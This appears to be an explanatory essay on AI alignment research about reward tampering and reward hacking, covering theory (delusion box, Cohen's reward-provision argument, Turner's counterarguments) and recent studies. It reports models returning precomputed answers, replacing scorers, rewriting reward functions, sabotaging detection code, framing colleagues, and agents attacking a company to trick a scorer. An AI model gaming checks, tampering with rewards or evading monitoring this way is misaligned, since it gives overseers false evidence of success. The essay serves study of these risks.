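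When Ev comes back, people still avoid pain and like sugar. They also eat ice cream, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take drugs to suppress the appetite and fertility she gave them. Most of this happened because humans put themselves in new situations by inventing things, not because of new species or a change of climate. Ev could not have predicted the details from her tests.

Ev's position is much closer to an AI developer's than evolution's is, because she chooses the rewards and the humans learn within their lifetimes. The story avoids Pope's main objection but keeps the weak version of the argument. It also meets two of his three conditions, since Ev's rewards leave out what she wants and she doesn't supervise the result.

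Byrnes uses the story to compare the two sides of the wider debate. Those who think capabilities generalize further than alignment expect an advanced AI to be like Ev's humans, repeatedly changing its own situation by producing ideas, discarding the bad ones and building on the rest. Those who think alignment generalizes further reply that people have preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but knows he is against it. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to new inventions.

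Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to how much supervision each side expects. People who work alongside an AI can tell it what they think of each new option as it appears, whereas Ev gave her humans no guidance for 100,000 years. He agrees that supervision during use would be a big improvement, but he remains mostly pessimistic because he expects people to build AIs that learn and invent on their own. He doesn't think testing beforehand can give high confidence, because he has seen a vast amount of human behaviour and is still very unsure what humanity will do in future.

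### Would selection restore the tie?

Jacob Cannell thinks natural selection succeeded in keeping human goals tied to reproduction. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he cites the human population, which he puts at more than 10,000 times that expected for a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually broke the tie to reproduction, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding and died out, and we don't. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, takes a broader view in which selection favours whatever keeps existing. Humanity might spread across the galaxies, which would be a remarkable success by that standard.

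Their critics reply that selection favours genes that increase their share of a population, whether or not the population grows. Sotala gives a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Eventually every plant is a tree. The trees shade one another and use energy to grow wood, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did. A large population is therefore weak evidence that its members pursue what selection favours.

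A commenter on Grace's essay points out that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so people would probably want them even if they cared nothing about their genes. The comparison with evolution should therefore reassure AI developers only if they want an AI to pursue something it would pursue anyway for its own purposes.

Selection is still acting on humans, though. People who want large families tend to leave more descendants, and if the desire is partly inherited, it should become more common. Cannell makes a similar argument about people who consciously try to spread their genes. A commenter on his essay puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman and expects groups with more children to replace those with fewer.

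How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose 10% of people have a trait that gives them 5% more children than everyone else, and their children always inherit it. The odds of having the trait start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 1.05 per generation, so it takes about 45 generations, or 1,350 years, for half the population to have it. If people with the trait had twice as many children as everyone else, it would take just over three generations, or about a century.

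Even a century is a long time compared with how quickly people's options change. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for less than 70 years. Another commenter on Cannell's essay argues that culture can alter family size before selection has much effect, and that people may use technology to resist the change. Selection also corrects a population by replacing its members, so it would not change the goals of people already alive. And it might only produce a stronger desire for children, which a later invention could again let people satisfy without passing on their genes, as in Soares's example of children made of silicon.

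AI developers can work much faster than natural selection. They can retrain a model within months and respond to its behavior as well as to how many copies of it survive. But if an AI can invent new options in days, a correction that takes months may come too late.

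## Can an agent satisfy its sensors without achieving the outcome?

An inventive agent might deliberately change what its sensors report, much as the lamp accidentally changed the thermostat's reading. If the agent's reward depends on those reports, this is reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward.

Feedback about the world always reaches an agent through some channel, such as a thermometer, a camera or a person typing in a score, so the reading depends on the channel as well as on the world. A thermostat can read 70°F because the room is at 70°F, or because the room is at 60°F and a lamp beside the thermostat adds 10°F. A second thermometer across the room would expose the lamp, but someone could warm that one too. Extra sensors make an accidental false result less likely, but they give less protection against an agent that is trying to produce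 one, because it can find out which sensors it has to alter.

Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from this in *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website. One is that a high reward from human operators isn't reliable evidence that an AI did what they wanted, because it could also get that reward by deceiving or replacing them. The other is that nobody knows of a test on a webcam's picture that, if passed, would guarantee the safety of the people outside the frame. He regards this as a fact about the world rather than about any particular AI. He grants that humans came to care, at least partly, about their surroundings, but says there is no known way to produce this on purpose with current training methods.

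This shows that false readings are possible. Whether an agent would choose them depends on what it is trying to achieve.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave four agents a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation before the agent receives it. All four agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run. According to the forum entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

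| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward, which is part of what it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set condition, as soon as possible | Writes those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
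| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not keep using it |

The agents have to learn that the box exists, but some will use it before they are confident that it does. If the reinforcement-learning agent expects an average reward of r without the box, out of a maximum of 1, it will start using the box by the time it gives the box's existence a probability of 1/(2 − r), which is 71% when r is 0.6. The goal-seeking agent's payoff halves with every step it has to wait. If real success takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the payoff from faking is 2⁷, or 128, times as large, so a probability of just under 1% that the box exists is enough.

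The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. Suppose it is trying to work out which of 1,000 possible worlds it is in, all of which contain the box. If it programs the box to show heads, it will see heads in all 1,000, so it can't rule any of them out. Looking at a real coin might rule out 500. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate but none to care about people, so it would value an informative experiment whether or not the experiment hurt anyone.

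Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which put an agent that attended only to its delusion box at risk. Under some conditions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays unchanged. It only has to fake the reward, so it can leave its other observations intact and still notice threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can't see threats.

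These results follow almost directly from the definitions. An agent that seeks a high number in its observations will set that number directly if it can. A trained agent might come to treat the number as information about something else and pursue that instead.

### Does reward follow the world or the reading?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a capable agent would investigate what determines its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains their reasoning by imagining a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box removes the problem of a badly chosen measure. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and gives it to an AI as its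 reward.

Everything the AI has seen fits at least two hypotheses:

- **The world hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The reading hypothesis:** reward equals the number the camera sees.

The AI can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Because of the way its makers wired it, the reward will be 1, and the world hypothesis will turn out to be false. The argument that an advanced agent would run this test, and that disaster would follow, needs six assumptions:

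1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the world hypothesis.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

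Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and gives the two hypotheses even odds. Ordinary behaviour earns 0.6 a step under either of them, or 60 in total. A step spent on the test earns 1 if the reading hypothesis is right and, at worst, 0 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.5. After that the agent knows the answer. Either it keeps the paper in place and earns 99 over the remaining steps, or it goes back to ordinary behaviour and earns 59.4. The average of those is 79.2, so the plan is worth:

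0.5 + 79.2 = 79.7

With 100 steps left, the agent prefers the test if it gives the reading hypothesis a probability of at least about 1.5%, but with five steps left the threshold rises to 23%. If people might notice the paper and switch the agent off for the rest of the 100 steps, the test stops being worthwhile once that risk passes about 25%. An agent too weak to escape notice would therefore leave the camera alone, and its good behaviour would be little evidence of what it would do with more power.

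Cohen also thinks small acts of tampering would only get the agent shut down. He expects an agent that could take control to do so, and then to spend all the energy it could get on protecting the camera, for instance against comets. Reducing a one-in-a-million risk to one in ten million would still raise its expected reward. People would lose out because they need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already warned in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) that reinforcement learning gives agents this incentive to seek power. Cohen thinks using other reward-maximising AIs as guards wouldn't solve the problem, because the most advanced agent could offer to secure their rewards too.

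His interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button that cancels the reading. Enough such corrections might make the reading hypothesis too complicated for the agent ever to consider, and he would like researchers to find out whether they do. He accepts that some agents would never consider it even without them. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than any theory involving planet Earth and a computer that somebody could interfere with.

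Assumption 4 fails for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, if tampering takes a long time to set up. But when tampering works immediately, even such an agent has a reason to tamper. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) consider an agent that can always set its reward to the maximum of 1, while real work earns at most r per step. They prove that tampering is better than working by at least 1 − r in every situation, however little the agent cares about the future. The "wireheading" in the title refers to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

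Africa and Ting also tested two small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give its one-sentence news summaries nearly full marks, while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05 out of 1. When an outside score was the reward, the quality was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since models also overrated their summaries when the grade didn't affect the reward, by about 0.55 compared with about 0.92 when it did. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right.

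Giving high grades earned reward, so training made high grades more common. Neither model had to test a hypothesis or want anything for this to happen. This result is much weaker than Cohen's conclusion, which concerns an agent that seeks control of its reward.

### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Alex Turner, who wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, thinks most trained agents would not seek reward itself. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), on his website TurnTrout, he argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, and that these need not include any thought about reward.

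Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise trash, grab it and drop it in the bin. Later the robot works out what the button does. It now knows that if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it want that. If it wants the trash put away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a habit of pressing it would mean putting away less trash.

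Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Mathematical proofs that learning converges on the highest-reward policy don't show that training must produce reward-seekers either, because they require the agent to try everything. Applied to people, the same reasoning would wrongly predict that a person's brain eventually forces them to cross the world for cocaine.

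Cohen's assumptions 1 and 2 presuppose that the agent uses its skill at forming hypotheses and planning to get more reward, which Turner denies. If the agent is instead trying to put away as much trash as possible, the paper test uses up a step of work and gains it nothing, whatever the odds. Cohen would treat the same objection as a challenge to assumption 3, because he would describe an agent that only wants to win at chess as one that is certain reward comes from winning. Both can agree that such agents are possible, but they differ over how often training will produce them.

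Cohen's best reason for expecting agents to seek reward is that useful agents will have to learn new tasks as they go. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another must work out what counts as success in each. To do this, it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could tamper with that observation. Turner's robot avoids this problem because its task never changes. The tasks of an assistant that works for many people do change, but it could treat a user's thanks as evidence of what the user wanted, as Russell's preference-learning agent would, and then it would gain nothing by faking the thanks.

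Turner limited his original argument to training methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without having it plan ahead with a model of the world. He agrees that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but doesn't think real training leads towards AIXI. In another essay on TurnTrout, he answers Yudkowsky's first point by saying that reward doesn't have to be a reliable measure of whether an AI is aligned, because it is meant to shape the AI, not to describe what the AI should want. He answers the second by saying that if nobody knows how to make an AI care about things in the world, the same is true of making it care about its sensors.

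That last reply weakens the prediction that an AI will seize its reward button, but it doesn't give developers a way to instill the goal they want. It is also a reason to doubt that the AI would adopt the camera's number as its goal by default.

Turner withdrew part of his case in 2025. He had assumed that an agent early in training wouldn't know about reward, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before their reinforcement learning begins. In his later essay on TurnTrout, he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task and interferes with the reward signal to get it. He cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* experiment, in which researchers tried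 to lead Claude gradually into rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models cheat on tasks far more often, for example by writing the expected answers into their code, but Turner counts this as finding an unintended solution rather than seeking reward for its own sake.

Newer evidence fits his view less well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used invented documents to change what models believed their grader rewarded. In one test, a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. As reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly did what the documents said the grader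 rewarded. When the researchers trained another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat, its average shift towards the behaviour the documents said was rewarded rose from 33% to 86%.

The o3 model did what it thought would score well without tampering with the scoring, so the result doesn't contradict Turner's prediction. The experiment also doesn't show why the model cared about the grader. OpenAI's account of the study notes that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. A related post, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, says of such evidence that "we can't tell what it is". In either case, whether this model kept its word depended heavily on what it thought somebody was rewarding.

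### Remedies for tampering

Cohen proposes removing the opportunity by sealing an AI and its operator in a room together and having the AI care only about the rewards it gets before the door opens. The AI could still learn from earlier sessions, but it would gain nothing from a plan that succeeded after the operator left. It might flatter or manipulate the operator during the session, which Cohen regards as bad but not disastrous. The drawback is that the outside world would get only what the operator could understand and take out of the room.

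Other proposals change what the agent wants. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard recommends model-based utility functions. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. Suppose a clever thermostat with such a goal considers putting the lamp next to its sensor. It predicts that the sensor would read 70°F while the room stayed at 60°F, and it judges the plan by the temperature of the room. If the lamp were already there, the thermostat would have a reason to remove it, since an accurate sensor helps it heat the room.

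This works only if the agent has an accurate model. Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair. That is a fair reply about false beliefs, which experience tends to correct. But someone also has to specify which part of the model the agent should care about. An engineer who builds a thermostat's model by hand can label one variable "room temperature", but a neural network's variables have no labels. If developers try to pick out the right variable by rewarding good readings, "temperature at the sensor" fits just as well, which is the same ambiguity as between the two hypotheses about the magic box.

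In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter consider an agent that might rewrite the program that calculates its reward. Under their principle, "current-RF optimization", the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for each box it stacks, and it can either stack ten boxes or rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 points for doing nothing. Its current function gives 10 points for stacking and 0 for the rewrite, so the robot stacks the boxes.

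This doesn't stop the robot from fooling the camera that counts the boxes. If its reward function takes the camera's picture as input, a photograph of ten stacked boxes scores 10. Preventing that requires a separate fix, such as Hibbard's. And if the developers want to correct the reward function, a robot that foresees the change may judge it by the old function and resist, as the Maverick Nanny would.

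*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes another approach, in which the agent never sees its reward and must estimate it through experiments that may have downsides. A high sensor reading is only evidence of a good result. The agent can distrust a sensor it has altered, provided its designers have correctly specified how the evidence relates to the result.

### Asking the model what it knows

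An AI that covers a camera usually knows what the cover hides. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, proposed finding ways to make the AI report that knowledge, a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. Its main example is an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. The owners watch through a camera and train the AI to choose plans that end with the diamond still appearing on camera. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners would see nothing wrong, but the AI may have had to represent the theft to predict what the camera would show.

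ARC wanted to train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The owners can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. In those cases, a reporter that draws on the AI's own information about the vault gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say. The two reporters disagree only when the camera footage misleads the person, which is when the owners most need a correct answer. ARC considered favouring simpler or faster reporters, but could describe situations in which training would still produce the one that predicts people. Friedl and colleagues' later proof about evaluators with predictable mistakes concerns the same difficulty.

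Researchers have had some success by looking inside models instead of relying on their answers. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer, though they did less well on questions harder than the ones they were trained on. The researchers had planted the errors themselves and already knew the right answers.

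Anthropic researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated questioning and simple tests of the model's behaviour failed to uncover its aim. Inside the network, a feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. The researchers were unsure whether finding that feature would have helped investigators who didn't already know what the model was doing.

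A reliable reporter would make a false reading much less dangerous, because the owners could ask about the diamond instead of trusting the picture. But the reporter wouldn't make the AI want to keep the diamond safe. The owners would still have to stop or retrain the AI, and they could do that only if it hadn't already locked them out of the vault.

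## What do AI models learn when they are rewarded for measured results?

The owners of the vault would reward any plan that ended with the diamond on camera. Developers train current AI models in a similar way on tasks whose results a program can check. In this outcome-based training, nobody shows the model how to do the task or grades its working. It is the closest thing today to letting feedback from the world shape an agent's goals, and it has four steps:

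1. The model makes several attempts at a task, such as writing a program to a given specification.
2. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.
3. Training compares the attempts and makes whatever the model did in the better ones more likely.
4. The model moves on to other tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above average and the six failures are 0.25 below it. Training makes what the model did in the successes more likely and what it did in the failures less likely, in proportion to those differences. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

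This kind of training has made AI models very good at mathematics and programming, where the check can come close to what people want. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. If a sound checker accepts a model's proof, the model has proved the statement, however it found the proof. Someone still has to write the statement correctly, but that is far easier than specifying what makes a person happy.

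Tests of computer programs leave more room for error. Suppose a model has to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that applies the calendar rule would pass, but so would one that returns true only for 2000 and 2024, even though it would be wrong about 2028. Testing a few hundred random years would expose the second function, but nobody can test a large program on everything its users might do. Also, the model's code often runs on the same computer as the tests, so it may be able to interfere with them, as Cohen's agent did with the camera.

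### When cheating pays

Whether training spreads a cheat depends on how often the cheat passes compared with honest work. In a simplified version of training, developers keep only the attempts that pass, and the model's next attempts have the same mix of cheating and honest work as the ones kept. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time, cheating always passes, and the model starts out cheating in 1% of its attempts.

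Suppose 100 out of 10,000 attempts are cheats, and all 100 cheats pass. Of the 9,900 honest attempts, 495 (5%) pass. Cheats therefore make up 17% of the successes, and after one more round they make up 80%. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time instead, the first round would raise the share of cheats only from 1% to 1.1%, and it would take 44 rounds to reach half. If the check caught most cheats, so that they passed less often than honest work, cheating would become rarer with each round.

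A model gains the most from cheating when it can barely do the task. Developers can't avoid training on such tasks, because a model learns nothing more from a problem it already solves every time.

Training also can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries. EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that Qwen 3 32B learned to cheat only slowly through reinforcement learning. The group also trained Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B directly on examples of cheating, then gave them 13 new kinds of loophole. The two models were about equally able to cheat, since both found about 35% of the loopholes when asked to look for them. But Qwen was less inclined to cheat. When nobody asked, it exploited fewer than 5% of the loopholes, while GPT-OSS exploited about 25%.

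### Reward hacking by o3

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents many cases, mostly involving OpenAI's o3, in programming and AI research tasks set by METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

In one task, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found and returned that answer. The program also interfered with the timing so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the scorer with a version that gave every answer full marks.

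How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On a broad set of software tasks called HCAST, it cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program there, or because the tasks were harder.

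These rates are probably too low. METR looked for cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the records of each run. People then reviewed the suspicious cases. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, the methods together found five cases, but the search for high scores missed two of them and the other model missed one.

Older game-playing agents exploited their scoring without any understanding of what their designers wanted. That explanation doesn't work for o3. After o3 planned the cheat with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

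Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, that increase could easily be due to chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs, though it may have recognised the story as contrived. The people who tried METR's tasks had been offered money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

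Later models were less likely to describe their cheating as wrong. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes security tests of five leading models in 2026, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All five took banned shortcuts without being prompted to cheat. When researchers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope, and it regards its figures as lower bounds.

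A model's statements about its own conduct are better evidence in some cases than in others. When o3 answered that its plan went against the user's intention, it showed that it could recognize the conflict. A model that denies cheating might have misunderstood the rules, or it might have learned that denials are well received.

### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to fool programming tests, a fairly minor offence, could make a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

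The researchers began with a model that had only learned to predict text. They taught it about several ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents or by describing the cheats in its instructions. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on some of the coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. They chose tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program with the code that signals success before any test had run.

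As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to behave worse in tests unrelated to passing a check, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its own aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

Three remedies worked:

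- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to cheat didn't pick up the other misconduct either.
- **Varying the safety training.** When the researchers used ordinary conversations for this training, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A wider range of situations helped.
- **Permitting the cheating.** The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. It went on cheating almost every time it could, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

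The model used the same cheats and got the same rewards from the check whether or not it had permission to cheat. Yet the two versions learned to behave very differently elsewhere, so the reward alone can't have determined what they learned. A likely explanation is that a model learns something about what kind of model it is when it breaks a rule, but not when it does something its instructions allow.

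The effect is less reliable in other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at UK AISI in 2026 with four openly available models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They kept only hard problems, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 5%, and found that this made cheating more consistent, as the arithmetic for hard tasks would predict.

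When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, even though the same instructions asked them not to. When the models had only read about the cheats in invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers ran each Olmo model twice in that version of the experiment, and then tested it for other misconduct:

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Overall misconduct score |
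|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Most of the misconduct came from the test in which a model could frame a colleague. Rates on the other tests were usually low, and two runs of the same model could differ considerably. In a version that combined the documents with the instructions, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat, but its misconduct score fell. Even before any reward, reading the documents raised the misconduct scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B.

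The results for inoculation prompting were unclear too. Of six sets of instructions tried on Olmo 7B, the inoculation instructions produced the most misconduct on the two tests in the table.

Golechha and colleagues offer several explanations for the weaker effect, but haven't tested them. Their tasks allowed only three cheats, which a model could memorise without learning anything more general. Smaller open models may also have a weaker sense of themselves as a particular character, and so be less likely to go from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". The two studies show that cheating can lead to other misconduct, and that how far it spreads depends on the model and on details of training that nobody yet understands well.

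### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives more recent rates. Gray Swan, a security company, put 20 models through 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat to complete an ordinary task. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists several of the results:

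| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The spread is strong evidence that capable models don't inevitably cheat a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available and cheated least, and one model cheated almost eight times as much as another from the same company. But these are finished products that differ in many ways, so the tracker can't show why some cheated less. Anthropic tentatively attributes a fall in biased reasoning among its own models to updated training environments, but it found no single root cause for their misconduct in cybersecurity incidents.

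Even the lowest rate could be a problem for someone who uses an agent all day. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of the situations where it could, and the situations are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 of them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day.

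Better checks can remove much of the cheating that remains. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of AI agents that use software tools, found that simple changes to make the test environment harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to about 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

In the same study, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The researchers suggest that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. If so, a test made of manageable tasks will overstate how honest a model would be on the problems people most want help with.

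### A habit or a goal?

A model that cheats might have learned a narrow habit from faulty checks. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without thinking about how anyone will score its work. Alternatively, the model might have the wrong goal, such as a high score, and cheat whenever it expects cheating to raise the score. Either model would behave the same way on a familiar task with a familiar loophole. If the loophole changes, the habit should fail, but a model with the wrong goal would look for another loophole.

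Models can learn habits from reward. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to the problems, although no answers had been provided. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model may have learned to do it in training. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a faulty reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several ended up persistently mentioning goblins. This seems better described as a habit than as a goal.

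Other behaviour is harder to explain as a habit. Højmark and colleagues asked one model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the request and answered 4. A memorised loophole would not produce that answer, because the model had to work out what the grader would reward.

A much larger incident in July 2026 suggests the same thing. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, studied the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This resembles the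 curiosity about the source of reward that Cohen predicted, since an agent that only repeated old tricks would have little use for information about the scorer.

The agents may have wanted to complete the task and treated the scorer as an obstacle, rather than valuing a high score for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself, and that they carry different risks. A model could also have both habits and goals. Training to cheat made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to its grader, but Højmark and colleagues found that it changed Kimi K2.5 far less.

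Cheating can be treated as a defect in the checks, and writing better ones is often the right remedy. A cheat that no longer passes stops becoming more common, whether the model cheats from habit or because its goal is a high score. But a better check corrects a model's goals only if it also changes what the model does when nobody is checking. Training that stops rewarding a habit of cheating should eventually remove the habit, but a model whose goal is a high score may learn only that honest work now earns one.

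Byrnes questions whether "reward hacking" is the right name for o3's behaviour. He reserves the term for getting a high reward in training by means that the designers didn't want, and a model in ordinary use receives no reward. METR similarly notes that it never gave the model its test scores as rewards, and it treats the cheating as a sign that the model had learned to cheat in training. The broader meaning of the term covers o3's behaviour in these tests, but Byrnes's distinction matters for explaining what caused it.

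He points out that METR's explanation is only one possibility. OpenAI could have used checks that were impossible to cheat, and the training might still have taught o3 to pursue results ruthlessly. That ruthlessness would then have led o3 to cheat for the first time when it was later given a task with a weak check. Outside researchers can't tell which happened, because they don't know what o3 did during its training.

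Golechha and colleagues' comparison runs offer a little evidence that sound checks may not be enough. The researchers trained the models the same way but disabled the cheats, so only honest solutions could pass. Olmo 7B still drifted slightly towards misconduct, though this could have other causes. If something similar happened to o3, OpenAI could have closed every loophole in its training tasks and still produced a model that would cheat when it found one elsewhere.

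## Can people's reactions steer a system back to what they intended?

People are more flexible than a checking program, which keeps rewarding the same loophole until somebody rewrites its code. If an assistant passes every check and still does something its user dislikes, the user can complain, and developers can use the complaint to change what the assistant gets rewarded for. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, have proposed building this kind of user feedback into the reward itself.

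In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the most capable AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. They think human ratings hold current models back, because an expert usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might reject an odd cake recipe that would have turned out well. They would rather reward an agent for what happens in the world, which they call a "grounded" reward. For the recipe, someone would bake the cake and say how it tasted.

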